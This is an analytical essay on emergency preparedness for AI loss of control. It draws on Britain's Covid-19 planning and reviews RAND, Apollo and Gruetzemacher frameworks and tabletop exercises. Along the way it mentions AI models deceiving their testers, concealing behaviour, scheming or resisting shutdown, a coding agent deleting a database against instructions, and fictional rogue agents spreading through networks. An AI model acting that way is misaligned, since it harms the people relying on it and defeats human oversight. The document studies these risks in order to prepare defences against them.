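The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms and exposure to risk. The United States and Britain received the highest scores. Within months, researchers were comparing the scores with deaths from Covid-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the index did not predict how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests had similar results, and several found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

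These comparisons had two problems. Well-prepared countries tend to count their dead more completely, which makes them look worse, and they often have older populations, which Covid-19 hit hardest. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both, after allowing for national income. In the raw figures, 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. After adding estimated unreported deaths, the associated death rate was 7% lower, and after also adjusting for age, it was about 10% lower. The first two results are statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the third is only barely distinguishable, with a range from zero to 19.5%. At 100 days the fully corrected difference was larger, at about 16%.

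The date of the comparison also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, calculated the correlation between scores and deaths, on a scale from −1 to 1, for Britain and major European Union countries. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, so higher scores went with more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths, as one would hope. One possible explanation is that the virus reached well-connected countries first.

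Preparedness on paper probably predicted performance, but weakly. With an average benefit of 10%, a country ranked near the top could still do badly, and Britain did, with about one in 300 people dying of Covid. Hallett also asks what Britain was supposed to be prepared for. Its plan was the 2011 strategy, which a perfectly prepared country would have used to manage several hundred thousand deaths.

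### When a different disease arrives

Mengesha and colleagues use British influenza planning as a warning to governments preparing for AI. They argue that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely work well in others, and that even the most likely scenario probably won't happen as predicted. Planning can still be useful, but a detailed plan determines what people buy and practise, and therefore what they neglect. They may need what they neglected if a different emergency arrives.

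Britain had little capacity to find and isolate infected people. The public health agency took "large scale" testing for a dangerous new disease to mean a few hundred cases, and England's four new centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Both arrangements suited a small outbreak, and the influenza plan didn't call for anything bigger.

Hancock argued that the choice of disease mattered less than the "flawed doctrine" of coping with a pandemic instead of trying to stop it. He had been in charge of that doctrine for 18 months, which gives him a reason to blame it on his predecessors. But the strategy's figures support him, since it accepted enormous numbers of deaths even if the pandemic matched its scenario exactly. Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that planners failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. This seems only part of the explanation,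 because Hallett's table of past pandemics shows that infection without symptoms was also widespread in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

The usual reply to the criticism that Britain planned for the wrong scenario is that planners should build general capacities, such as testing, stockpiles and clear authority, which are useful in many emergencies. The main evidence is South Korea, which quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak in 2015. Afterwards it added spare beds and isolation rooms, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 appeared in January 2020, South Korea detected cases and isolated carriers early, while Britain had to build mass testing from scratch.

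This example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that capacities transfer very far. MERS and Covid-19 are both respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses, so a critic could say that South Korea had prepared for something closer to the right scenario. Hallett's account of what South Korea built also relies heavily on a witness statement by Jeremy Hunt, a former British health secretary.

Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal may be a better test, since they had nothing to do with disease. They delayed the work on influenza, but they left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Oliver Dowden, a minister responsible for the preparations, somewhat overstated their value when he said they had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19.

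General capacities can also fail for ordinary reasons. The health department's top official said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but some places ran short, and Hancock said it was difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. It was also unclear who had authority over health checks on travellers. The British government controls the border, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are partly responsible for health measures, and Hancock told the inquiry that this caused confusion. Officials could have settled who was responsible years earlier without knowing which disease was coming.

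## Response plans written for loss of control, 2024 to 2026

Much of the early planning for loss of control over AI deals with basic questions of responsibility, such as whom a worried engineer should call. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government should settle these questions before an emergency.

They used an invented scenario to show why. At an AI company, the current model has made research two or three times as fast, and early estimates suggest the next model will make it ten times as fast. Tests show that the next model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who check it. The company still uses it to automate much of its research because it fears losing to a less careful competitor. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

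The paper makes ten recommendations. The government would staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, interview AI companies' employees regularly, and place inspectors inside the companies, as it does at nuclear plants. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. Officials would also write plans for particular scenarios, decide what would trigger them, and hold drills. The measures differ widely in how much they would burden companies before anything goes wrong, from a hotline that requires nothing of them until somebody calls to resident inspectors they must accommodate from the first day.

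The scenario rests on assumptions that AI researchers dispute, for example that developers may be unable to control the goals of their most powerful systems. Wasil and colleagues say they are looking for "plausibility, not certainty", and argue that scientists may not agree about the danger until an emergency is very close. Plausibility is a reasonable standard for choosing which scenarios to examine, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on each, since there are far more plausible disasters than any government could prepare for. It helps that many of the proposals don't depend on one scenario. Wasil and colleagues also consider the theft of a powerful model and the use of a public model to make biological weapons, and the same hotline, emergency unit and drills would be useful for both.

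### Three steps and the gap at each

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is broader than the Safety Report's and includes incidents in which control is easy to regain.

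Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, which makes detection harder. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than it does in use. Once a developer releases a model openly, other people can modify it with hardly any oversight. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also ask researchers to make the tests more reliable and governments to track large computing resources.

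The report found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the companies' safety frameworks. An employee who sees something alarming may therefore have no rule for when to alert the chief executive, who may have no rule for when to contact the government. The report recommends that developers write such rules and practise them regularly, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider requiring companies to report incidents.

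Containment depends on early detection and may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may not be enough. Somani and colleagues ask developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and governments to help protect models from theft.

Each step depends on the one before, so moderate weaknesses compound. If detection, escalation and containment each worked 80% of the time, independently of one another, the whole response would work only 51% of the time. Perfect containment would raise that to 64%. A company that has spent heavily on an emergency shut-off switch might therefore gain more from deciding who is allowed to use it than from improving the switch further.

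Other organisations have since tried to supply the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) defines a scale of warning levels. At Level 2, incidents are isolated, or several research findings point to the same problem. At Level 3, incidents form a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain.

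An emergency plan that started at Level 5 would start too late. Starting at Level 3 leaves more time, but an official might then have to interrupt a company's business over a pattern that has not yet hurt anybody. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that even well-designed escalation rules cannot work without shared definitions and adequate data, and lists loss of control among the areas where the definitions are weakest.

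### Grading a loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to supply better definitions. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, sorts incidents into three grades. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, as when a coding system deleted a company's database after people had told it not to change anything. A *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it. A *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Apollo doesn't count Deviations as loss of control at all. (Its "Strict" grade is much narrower than the Safety Report's definition.)

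The grades combine severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started, not how long it takes to repair the damage.

The playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of those ended in human extinction. The other eight were classed as Bounded, and the lowest cost estimate among them was about $30 billion.

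Apollo separates a Deviation from a Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. But the same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, that could therefore be a national-level event by the government's standard but only a Deviation by Apollo's. A government that adopted Apollo's grades should probably use the $100 million threshold, adjusted for inflation, at least for infrastructure.

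Stix and colleagues also used a single cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence, because the scenarios gave too little detail to separate them. Responders need to tell the two apart, since a disaster that is over in an hour mostly calls for repairs, while a small problem that nobody can stop calls for containment. The playbook lists cases where severity and persistence differ as a subject for future research.

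Even so, the grades could prevent some confusion. A minister who hears that a company has "lost control" of a model should ask how much damage the model is doing and whether anybody can stop it.

### Whether it is only a matter of time

Apollo also makes the stronger claim that society is very unlikely to avoid the threat of loss of control forever, although it declines to estimate the threat's probability. This claim is hard to reconcile with planning for an event without predicting it. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to become more capable, and expect competition to push companies and governments into giving these systems more access and more important work. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary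 malfunction of the kind that affects all complicated machines. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction.

One of the argument's two weak points is the move from "something will go wrong" to "something will go wrong badly enough". Apollo's example of an ordinary malfunction is an old language model that, when asked about a certain rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Society would have to be very fragile for a fault like that to cause a catastrophe. Apollo would reply that a state of vulnerability means exactly this fragility. But then the argument depends almost entirely on whether society gets into that state, and answering that means predicting what companies and governments will choose to do.

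The other weak point is the word "eventually". If the chance of a loss of control were 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63%, and it would keep rising towards certainty. But if the annual chance started at 1% and halved every ten years as people learned from smaller failures, the total would never exceed about 18%. A loss of control is therefore nearly certain in the long run only if the annual risk doesn't fall fast enough. More capable systems could increase that risk, but the playbook doesn't establish whether it will rise or fall.

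Most of Apollo's advice doesn't depend on the strong claim. Apollo recommends avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability and, if society reaches it anyway, using several layers of safeguards to prevent loss of control. Those layers include emergency response plans that officials can easily put into effect. Someone who put the chance of loss of control at 5% could support all of these measures.

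### Limiting what a system can reach

Because experts disagree about which abilities make a model dangerous, Stix and colleagues suggest controlling the model's surroundings instead. They identify three factors an organisation can limit now.

The *deployment context* is the job a system does and where it does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues consider critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research to be high-stakes settings, and think organisations should refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. An *affordance* is something in the system's environment that it can use to affect the world, such as an email account. A *permission* is what the organisation authorises the system to do with it. A system with access to a social media site might be allowed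 to read posts but not publish them.

For each affordance, a manager would ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. An AI system that summarises patients' records for a hospital, for example, would need to read the records but not change them, and it would not need access to the payroll. This is the established security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access the job requires. It would be good practice even without concern about losing control of AI, since it also limits the damage from hackers and faulty software.

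These limits mainly serve to prevent incidents, but they also make it easier to respond to one, because there are fewer things to switch off. Their main drawback is that they make the AI less useful. An assistant that has to ask before sending every email saves less time, and the company that removes the restriction first may gain an advantage. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to weaken the limits over time, which seems right.

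### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework deals with what happens after such limits have failed. It classifies incidents as accidental or adversarial when regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

Loss of control can be accidental, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, or when an organisation depends on AI for so long that its staff forget how to work without it. It can also be adversarial, meaning that an AI system works against the people trying to control it. Responders can usually stop an accident by separating the systems involved, but an adversarial system can adapt to what they do.

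Gruetzemacher therefore recommends *circuit-breakers* for accidents. These are automatic mechanisms, set up in advance, that interrupt a process when it passes a safe limit and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. For adversarial incidents the framework recommends *escalation*, a planned series of increasingly severe measures. More senior people have to authorise each step, and it stays in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Three classes of response apply to both kinds of incident:

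| Class | Disruption | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic shut-off switches, speed limits, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks into sections | Restricting networks and computing power, with international coordination |
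| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Circuit-breakers are politically easier to adopt because companies and regulators already use them elsewhere. They are a poor fit for Class 2, since a false alarm could itself cause a disaster.

### A run on antibiotics

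To illustrate the scheme, suppose 2,000 hospitals use AI agents to order medicines, and a factory fire delays deliveries of one antibiotic. A few agents order extra to be safe. The suppliers' agents interpret this as a surge in demand and start rationing, so the hospitals' agents order even more. By the afternoon they have ordered six months' supply, and trucks are taking the antibiotic away from hospitals that need it. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of accident a "cascade event" and compares it to a sudden financial market crash.

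A Class 0 circuit-breaker could be a limit in each hospital's ordering system. If an agent tried to order more than three times the usual daily amount, the system would block the order until a pharmacist approved it. If most hospitals had such a limit, the cascade would end quickly, though pharmacists would spend a tedious afternoon reviewing orders. If the limit broke, the system should block all of the agent's orders.

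Many hospitals might not have such limits. In a Deloitte survey cited by RAND, only one in five companies already adopting AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Without the limits, the health regulator might have to use a Class 1 measure and order every hospital to suspend automated purchasing. The regulator would need the legal power to do this and a way to reach 2,000 hospitals within the hour. The hospitals would need staff who still knew how to order medicines themselves.

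Next, engineers would remove the cause, perhaps by preventing the agents from treating one another's orders as evidence of a shortage. The system would restart in a "safe mode", in which agents suggested orders and people approved them. To recover, hospitals would move the antibiotic back to where patients needed it, and the regulator might require limits everywhere. Gruetzemacher would also judge the recovery by whether it preserved normal government and left people free to change course later, which would matter far more after a national shutdown than in the antibiotic case.

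A Class 2 measure would be inappropriate here, because shutting down national infrastructure would stop the deliveries altogether. As a general rule, Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would do. But this rule is based on damage already done. Suppose that suspending automated purchasing would cost $40 million, and that the cascade has so far cost $5 million but doubles every hour. Under the rule, the regulator would wait three hours. Three hours after that, without a suspension, the damage would be $320 million. It would be better to compare the cost of acting with the future damage that acting would prevent, although this requires a forecast when people understand the incident least.

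The example also shows a problem with the categories. If pharmacists could end the cascade in an afternoon, regaining control would not be extremely costly, so the incident would not meet the definition the framework adopts. Class 0 seems to cover many ordinary AI accidents as well as the start of some catastrophic ones. This is useful in practice because a company can test a Class 0 measure on real failures long before any loss of control.

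Responders might not know whether they were facing an accident or an adversary. They might restart everything too soon if they mistook an adversary for an accident, while mistaking a software fault for an adversary could leave hospitals without their ordering systems for days. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. A sensible compromise would be to use automatic circuit-breakers at the start of any incident, because they are quick, but to restart as carefully as if there were an adversary.

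### Shutdowns that leaders could bear to order

A plan that includes a national shutdown is useful only if somebody would order one. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, shows how unattractive the most extreme measures are. It considers three that the United States might try alone, at short notice and with global effect, if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

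The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. They might wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack and retaliate. Their effect on computers inside buildings is also highly uncertain.

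Shutting down the global internet would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic and industrial control systems. The internet has no central switch, so a shutdown would probably require help from many companies and foreign governments. Responders would then have to coordinate the rest of their work without the internet. The third option, specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, is still speculative, and people could lose control of those tools as well.

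Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. The paper deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so it is much stronger evidence against Class 2 responses than against the milder ones.

Gruetzemacher proposes making society more resilient to the response itself. The priorities are food, medicines and electricity. Food may be the easiest to start with, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Food stocks would also help in a war, a severe storm or a cyberattack, so at least some of this preparation could be worth doing even if loss of control never happens.

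Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost $500 billion and would prevent $5 trillion of damage if a warning were real. It would be worth ordering only if the chance that the warning was real exceeded 10%. If better preparation reduced the cost to $100 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%. Leaders could then act earlier, on weaker evidence. They would also order more unnecessary shutdowns, though each would do less harm.

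Leaders who haven't prepared for the side effects of a drastic measure will probably hesitate to order it, and the measure will probably be more expensive when they do, but they sometimes order it anyway. Britain's government, for example, closed much of the economy in March 2020 even though it had no economic plan for doing so.

### Deterrence and other untested claims

No loss of control in the Safety Report's sense has happened, so none of these plans has been tested in a real one. Gruetzemacher writes that the framework needs significant further work before anyone could put it into practice, and that it doesn't cover international coordination, which any large incident would require.

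Some parts have better support than others. Circuit-breakers have a long record in stock markets and power grids, where conditions favour them. An exchange controls all the trading on its system and knows exactly what to stop, and a mistaken halt does limited harm. A regulator facing thousands of AI agents run by different companies would have none of these advantages. The escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where nobody ever had to go very far up it. Clarke's warning about fantasy documents applies here, because the confidence each analogy inspires comes from a field where people have more experience.

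The group of people who could find such weaknesses is also small. Gruetzemacher was one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper and cites Vermeer's work heavily. This isn't improper in a new field, but plans for shutting down a country's infrastructure need criticism from people who run power grids and hospitals.

Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover has the weakest support, and the case for food reserves is stronger without it. The paper cites experiments in which AI models schemed or resisted being shut down, but these don't show that a model would consider a country's food reserves before deciding what to do. For deterrence to work, a system would have to know about the preparations, believe that leaders would use the containment measures, and have something to lose by trying. The last condition may not hold because, as Gruetzemacher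 notes, a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

### Whether preparing for failure weakens prevention

Some critics object to any planning for loss of control because of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when protected from the consequences. A government that believes it can contain a rogue AI may allow companies to build riskier systems.

The way some planners present their proposals gives this objection some force. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), and explicitly do not seek to restrict the pace of progress. Politicians who don't want to restrict a profitable industry may welcome resilience as a cheaper alternative. In *An International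 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely. In their view, even a good response plan could do harm if it made that agreement less likely.

If a response plan made people less cautious, the harm would depend on how well the plan worked. Suppose the chance of a loss of control is 4%, and a plan would reduce the damage by a fifth. If the loss of caution raised the chance to 5%, the benefit would disappear. A plan that halved the damage would still be worth having unless the chance doubled. So weak plans are more dangerous, particularly if people believe they are strong. Where recovery is impossible, any loss of caution makes matters worse.

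The older cases offer some evidence that plans can make people complacent. Skinner and Reilly thought the oil spill plans in Alaska may have had that effect, and Hancock said he was reassured to learn that a board was dealing with the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, when much of the work was unfinished. Neither case shows how much prevention suffered as a result. In both, people were reassured because they thought the preparations were better than they were.

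Serious planning for loss of control can also leave policymakers with little reason to feel safe. Vermeer set out to study responses and concluded that, because they were weak, prevention was of "paramount importance". Somani and colleagues ask for better safety research and security along with their emergency measures, and Apollo's first priority is avoiding the state of vulnerability.

Another reply is that preparation can't displace prevention that nobody was going to undertake. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a three-round survey, conducted in early 2025, of 24 American experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical as the survey went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. This makes the objection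 less urgent but doesn't fully answer it, because political conditions change, and a government that has already committed its money and attention to response may be slower to use an opportunity for prevention.

Moral hazard is also worse when whoever takes the risk doesn't pay for the protection. If taxpayers fund the emergency stocks and the spare power lines while AI companies keep the profits from riskier systems, the companies have less reason to be careful. Governments could charge the companies part of the cost, and charge more for systems with weaker safeguards, as insurers do.

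## Rehearsing the crisis: RAND's exercises and the companies' own

Planners can't test a plan for responding to a loss of control over AI on a real case, so they use table-top exercises, discussions in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. RAND has run many of these exercises on advanced AI, using a method it first developed for nuclear weapons.

### The "Day After" method

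In the early 1990s RAND wanted to know how the US government might respond if somebody used a nuclear weapon after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how more than 200 people from government, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations worked through four invented crises. One began with Moscow losing central control of the Soviet arsenal. The study calls the project "fundamentally exploratory" because it aimed to find out which issues would come up and which policies participants would consider.

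*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog post on gaming, describes a full exercise as having three stages. Participants first respond to a crisis as it unfolds. They then see the situation on the "day after", when their first measures have usually proved inadequate. Finally, they go back to the time before the crisis and ask what somebody could have done to make the response work. The last stage is the most useful for contingency planning because it turns complaints about what was missing into a list of things to prepare.

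RAND now applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition. The reason, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), is that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to foresee in detail, that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to crises and particular incidents rather than in advance. The paper argues that officials can still prepare for those crises by working out what they would need to know, what they would need to be able to do, and which plans they would want ready.

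This forecast about governments seems fairly safe. Alaska, for example, made Alyeska keep proper equipment for oil spills only after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Chorev and Predd add that ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary today may seem obvious after a crisis, which is a reason to write them down now.

RAND had run 52 exercises on nine AI scenarios by the time it published its first results. The number of exercises is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Girven, who introduced the series for RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

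### Robot Insurgency

RAND's scenario about loss of control is called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The crisis was set in the near future, with politics and technology much as they were in 2025.

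In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck computer-controlled machines, including driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The group has to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

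The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. This situation would probably meet the Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control, since many participants thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

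The groups varied a great deal:

| Run | Senior officials, current or former | Government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Current or former officials therefore held only 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the fourth run. In the third run, the cabinet consisted mostly of junior analysts.

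### Who did it?

In all four runs, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would stop China from using the confusion to act elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI agents spread further.

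These responses conflict, because the United States can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese officials to help search the world's data centres. Participants therefore wanted the government to invest in ways of quickly identifying who was behind an attack (attribution).

Knowing who is responsible would be valuable, but officials might not need to be certain before they respond. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. Mobilising against China would do $10 trillion of damage if the AI is responsible, because it would spread while the two countries prepared to fight. Cooperating with China would do $4 trillion of damage if China is responsible. The expected cost is then $4 trillion for mobilising (40% of $10 trillion) and $2.4 trillion for cooperating (60% of $4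 trillion). Cooperating is the better choice until officials are about 71% sure that China is responsible. With different costs, mobilising could easily be better, so it would help if officials had thought about the cost of each mistake beforehand.

Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and called these "no-regret" options. They suggested:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communication systems
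- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless cars.

Participants used "no-regret" more narrowly than usual, to mean only that officials wouldn't regret a measure once they learned who the attacker was. Better cyberdefences might well be worthwhile even if no attack ever came, but isolating a data centre would not.

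### What the participants lacked

Every group wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. Participants didn't know which machines were vulnerable, or whether anybody could switch off some without switching off all of them. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, including some abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an intruder might disable a software switch. Two groups also discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

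Participants wanted a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, work out who had made it, and tell whether the attack was an accident. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so the team might have to include their staff. In the second turn, every group also wanted:

- some way to attack the rogue agents
- backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care
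- a private channel to Beijing, set up before the crisis.

Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the report's four authors, had already examined that last idea for RAND and found it unpromising.

The participants also asked for written plans, including rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and a way to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack. Two groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public but couldn't agree on its content. Some thought the government might have to ask people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others pointed out that people might destroy machines the country needed for its recovery.

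Many of these requests would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack. Requests for the means to attack a rogue AI, and for some theory of its goals, are much harder to justify to someone who thinks a robot insurgency is absurd.

### Exercises with European officials

RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises of this kind in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, so these groups were more like the people who would handle a real crisis than most of the American groups were.

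The scenario concerned criminal misuse, not loss of control. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials' government had funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that wouldn't stop criminals from running copies of the second model on their own computers.

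The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues therefore listed thresholds agreed in advance among the priorities. Somani and colleagues had found that the companies' safety frameworks also lacked such thresholds. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, which the developer had obvious reasons to play down. They wanted their own technical experts and saw public funding as a way to make developers share more information.

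These results are relevant to loss of control because a government would need thresholds and independent experts in either case, but they provide no evidence about how officials would deal with an AI system acting on its own.

### What the companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too, but outsiders know much less about them. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), several companies joined federal officials in June 2024 for the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on an important AI system, with the AI as the target rather than the attacker.

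More recent planning concerns what happens to the companies after a disaster. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they assumed that Democrats in Congress would then move fast to shut AI down.

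An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is a clear example of planning for an event without predicting it. It is compatible with Curi's reporting that many leading AI researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and that many people in the industry expect one within six to twelve months.

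More worryingly, according to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. This isn't necessarily cynical, since RAND also expects policy to follow crises, and Congress would probably write a better law with some technical knowledge. But educating Congress mostly limits the political damage to the companies, and a better law would not help a hospital that has already lost power.

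The companies may also rehearse practical matters, such as who can suspend a model at three in the morning and whom they would call in the government. Curi's report doesn't describe any such drills, and OpenAI's statement is too general to show whether it runs them. The companies could answer the suspicion fairly easily by letting outsiders watch, as Alyeska did with its oil spill drills, and publishing what went wrong.

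### Who was in the room

The main objections to RAND's exercises are that they used small, selected groups, built the threat into the scenario, and had no comparison group.

RAND chose people for their experience and knowledge, and found many of them through their work on AI policy or on the recommendation of earlier invitees. Fifty such people can't represent the government. The groups' ignorance is also hard to interpret, because others in the government may know what the participants didn't. Participants didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, for example, so they fell back on a list of critical sectors from the Department of Homeland Security, which RAND doesn't name as a source of participants. Someone who runs a power grid might have answered the question quickly.

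A real Principals Committee would also lack engineers, but its members could call their staff. Smith and colleagues could answer much of this objection by asking the relevant agencies which of the listed gaps are real.

RAND's own analysts also wrote the scenario, watched the discussions and decided which points mattered most. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) openly acknowledges this problem in a different AI game, Intelligence Rising, warning that the course of a game depends on what its facilitators know and that their personal and professional biases enter at several stages.

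### A scenario that supplies its own threat

Disputes about such exercises are older than the Day After method. In 1964 three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, argued about the value of crisis games in a series of internal papers. RAND published the exchange in 1991 because Levine thought the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine worried that players would start to see a plausible scenario as probable because they had spent time in it. He also thought readers would treat the results as evidence for a policy even when they weren't.

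RAND's earlier work gives his first worry some support. In 1995 RAND ran a Day After exercise on cyberwar six times, using a scenario about a conflict with Iran. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, found that participants didn't agree on how serious the threat was, but that their opinions almost always shifted in the same direction during the exercise, apparently towards greater concern. Participants may have learned something, or two hours of imaginary disaster may make anyone more worried, and we can't tell which from the exercise.

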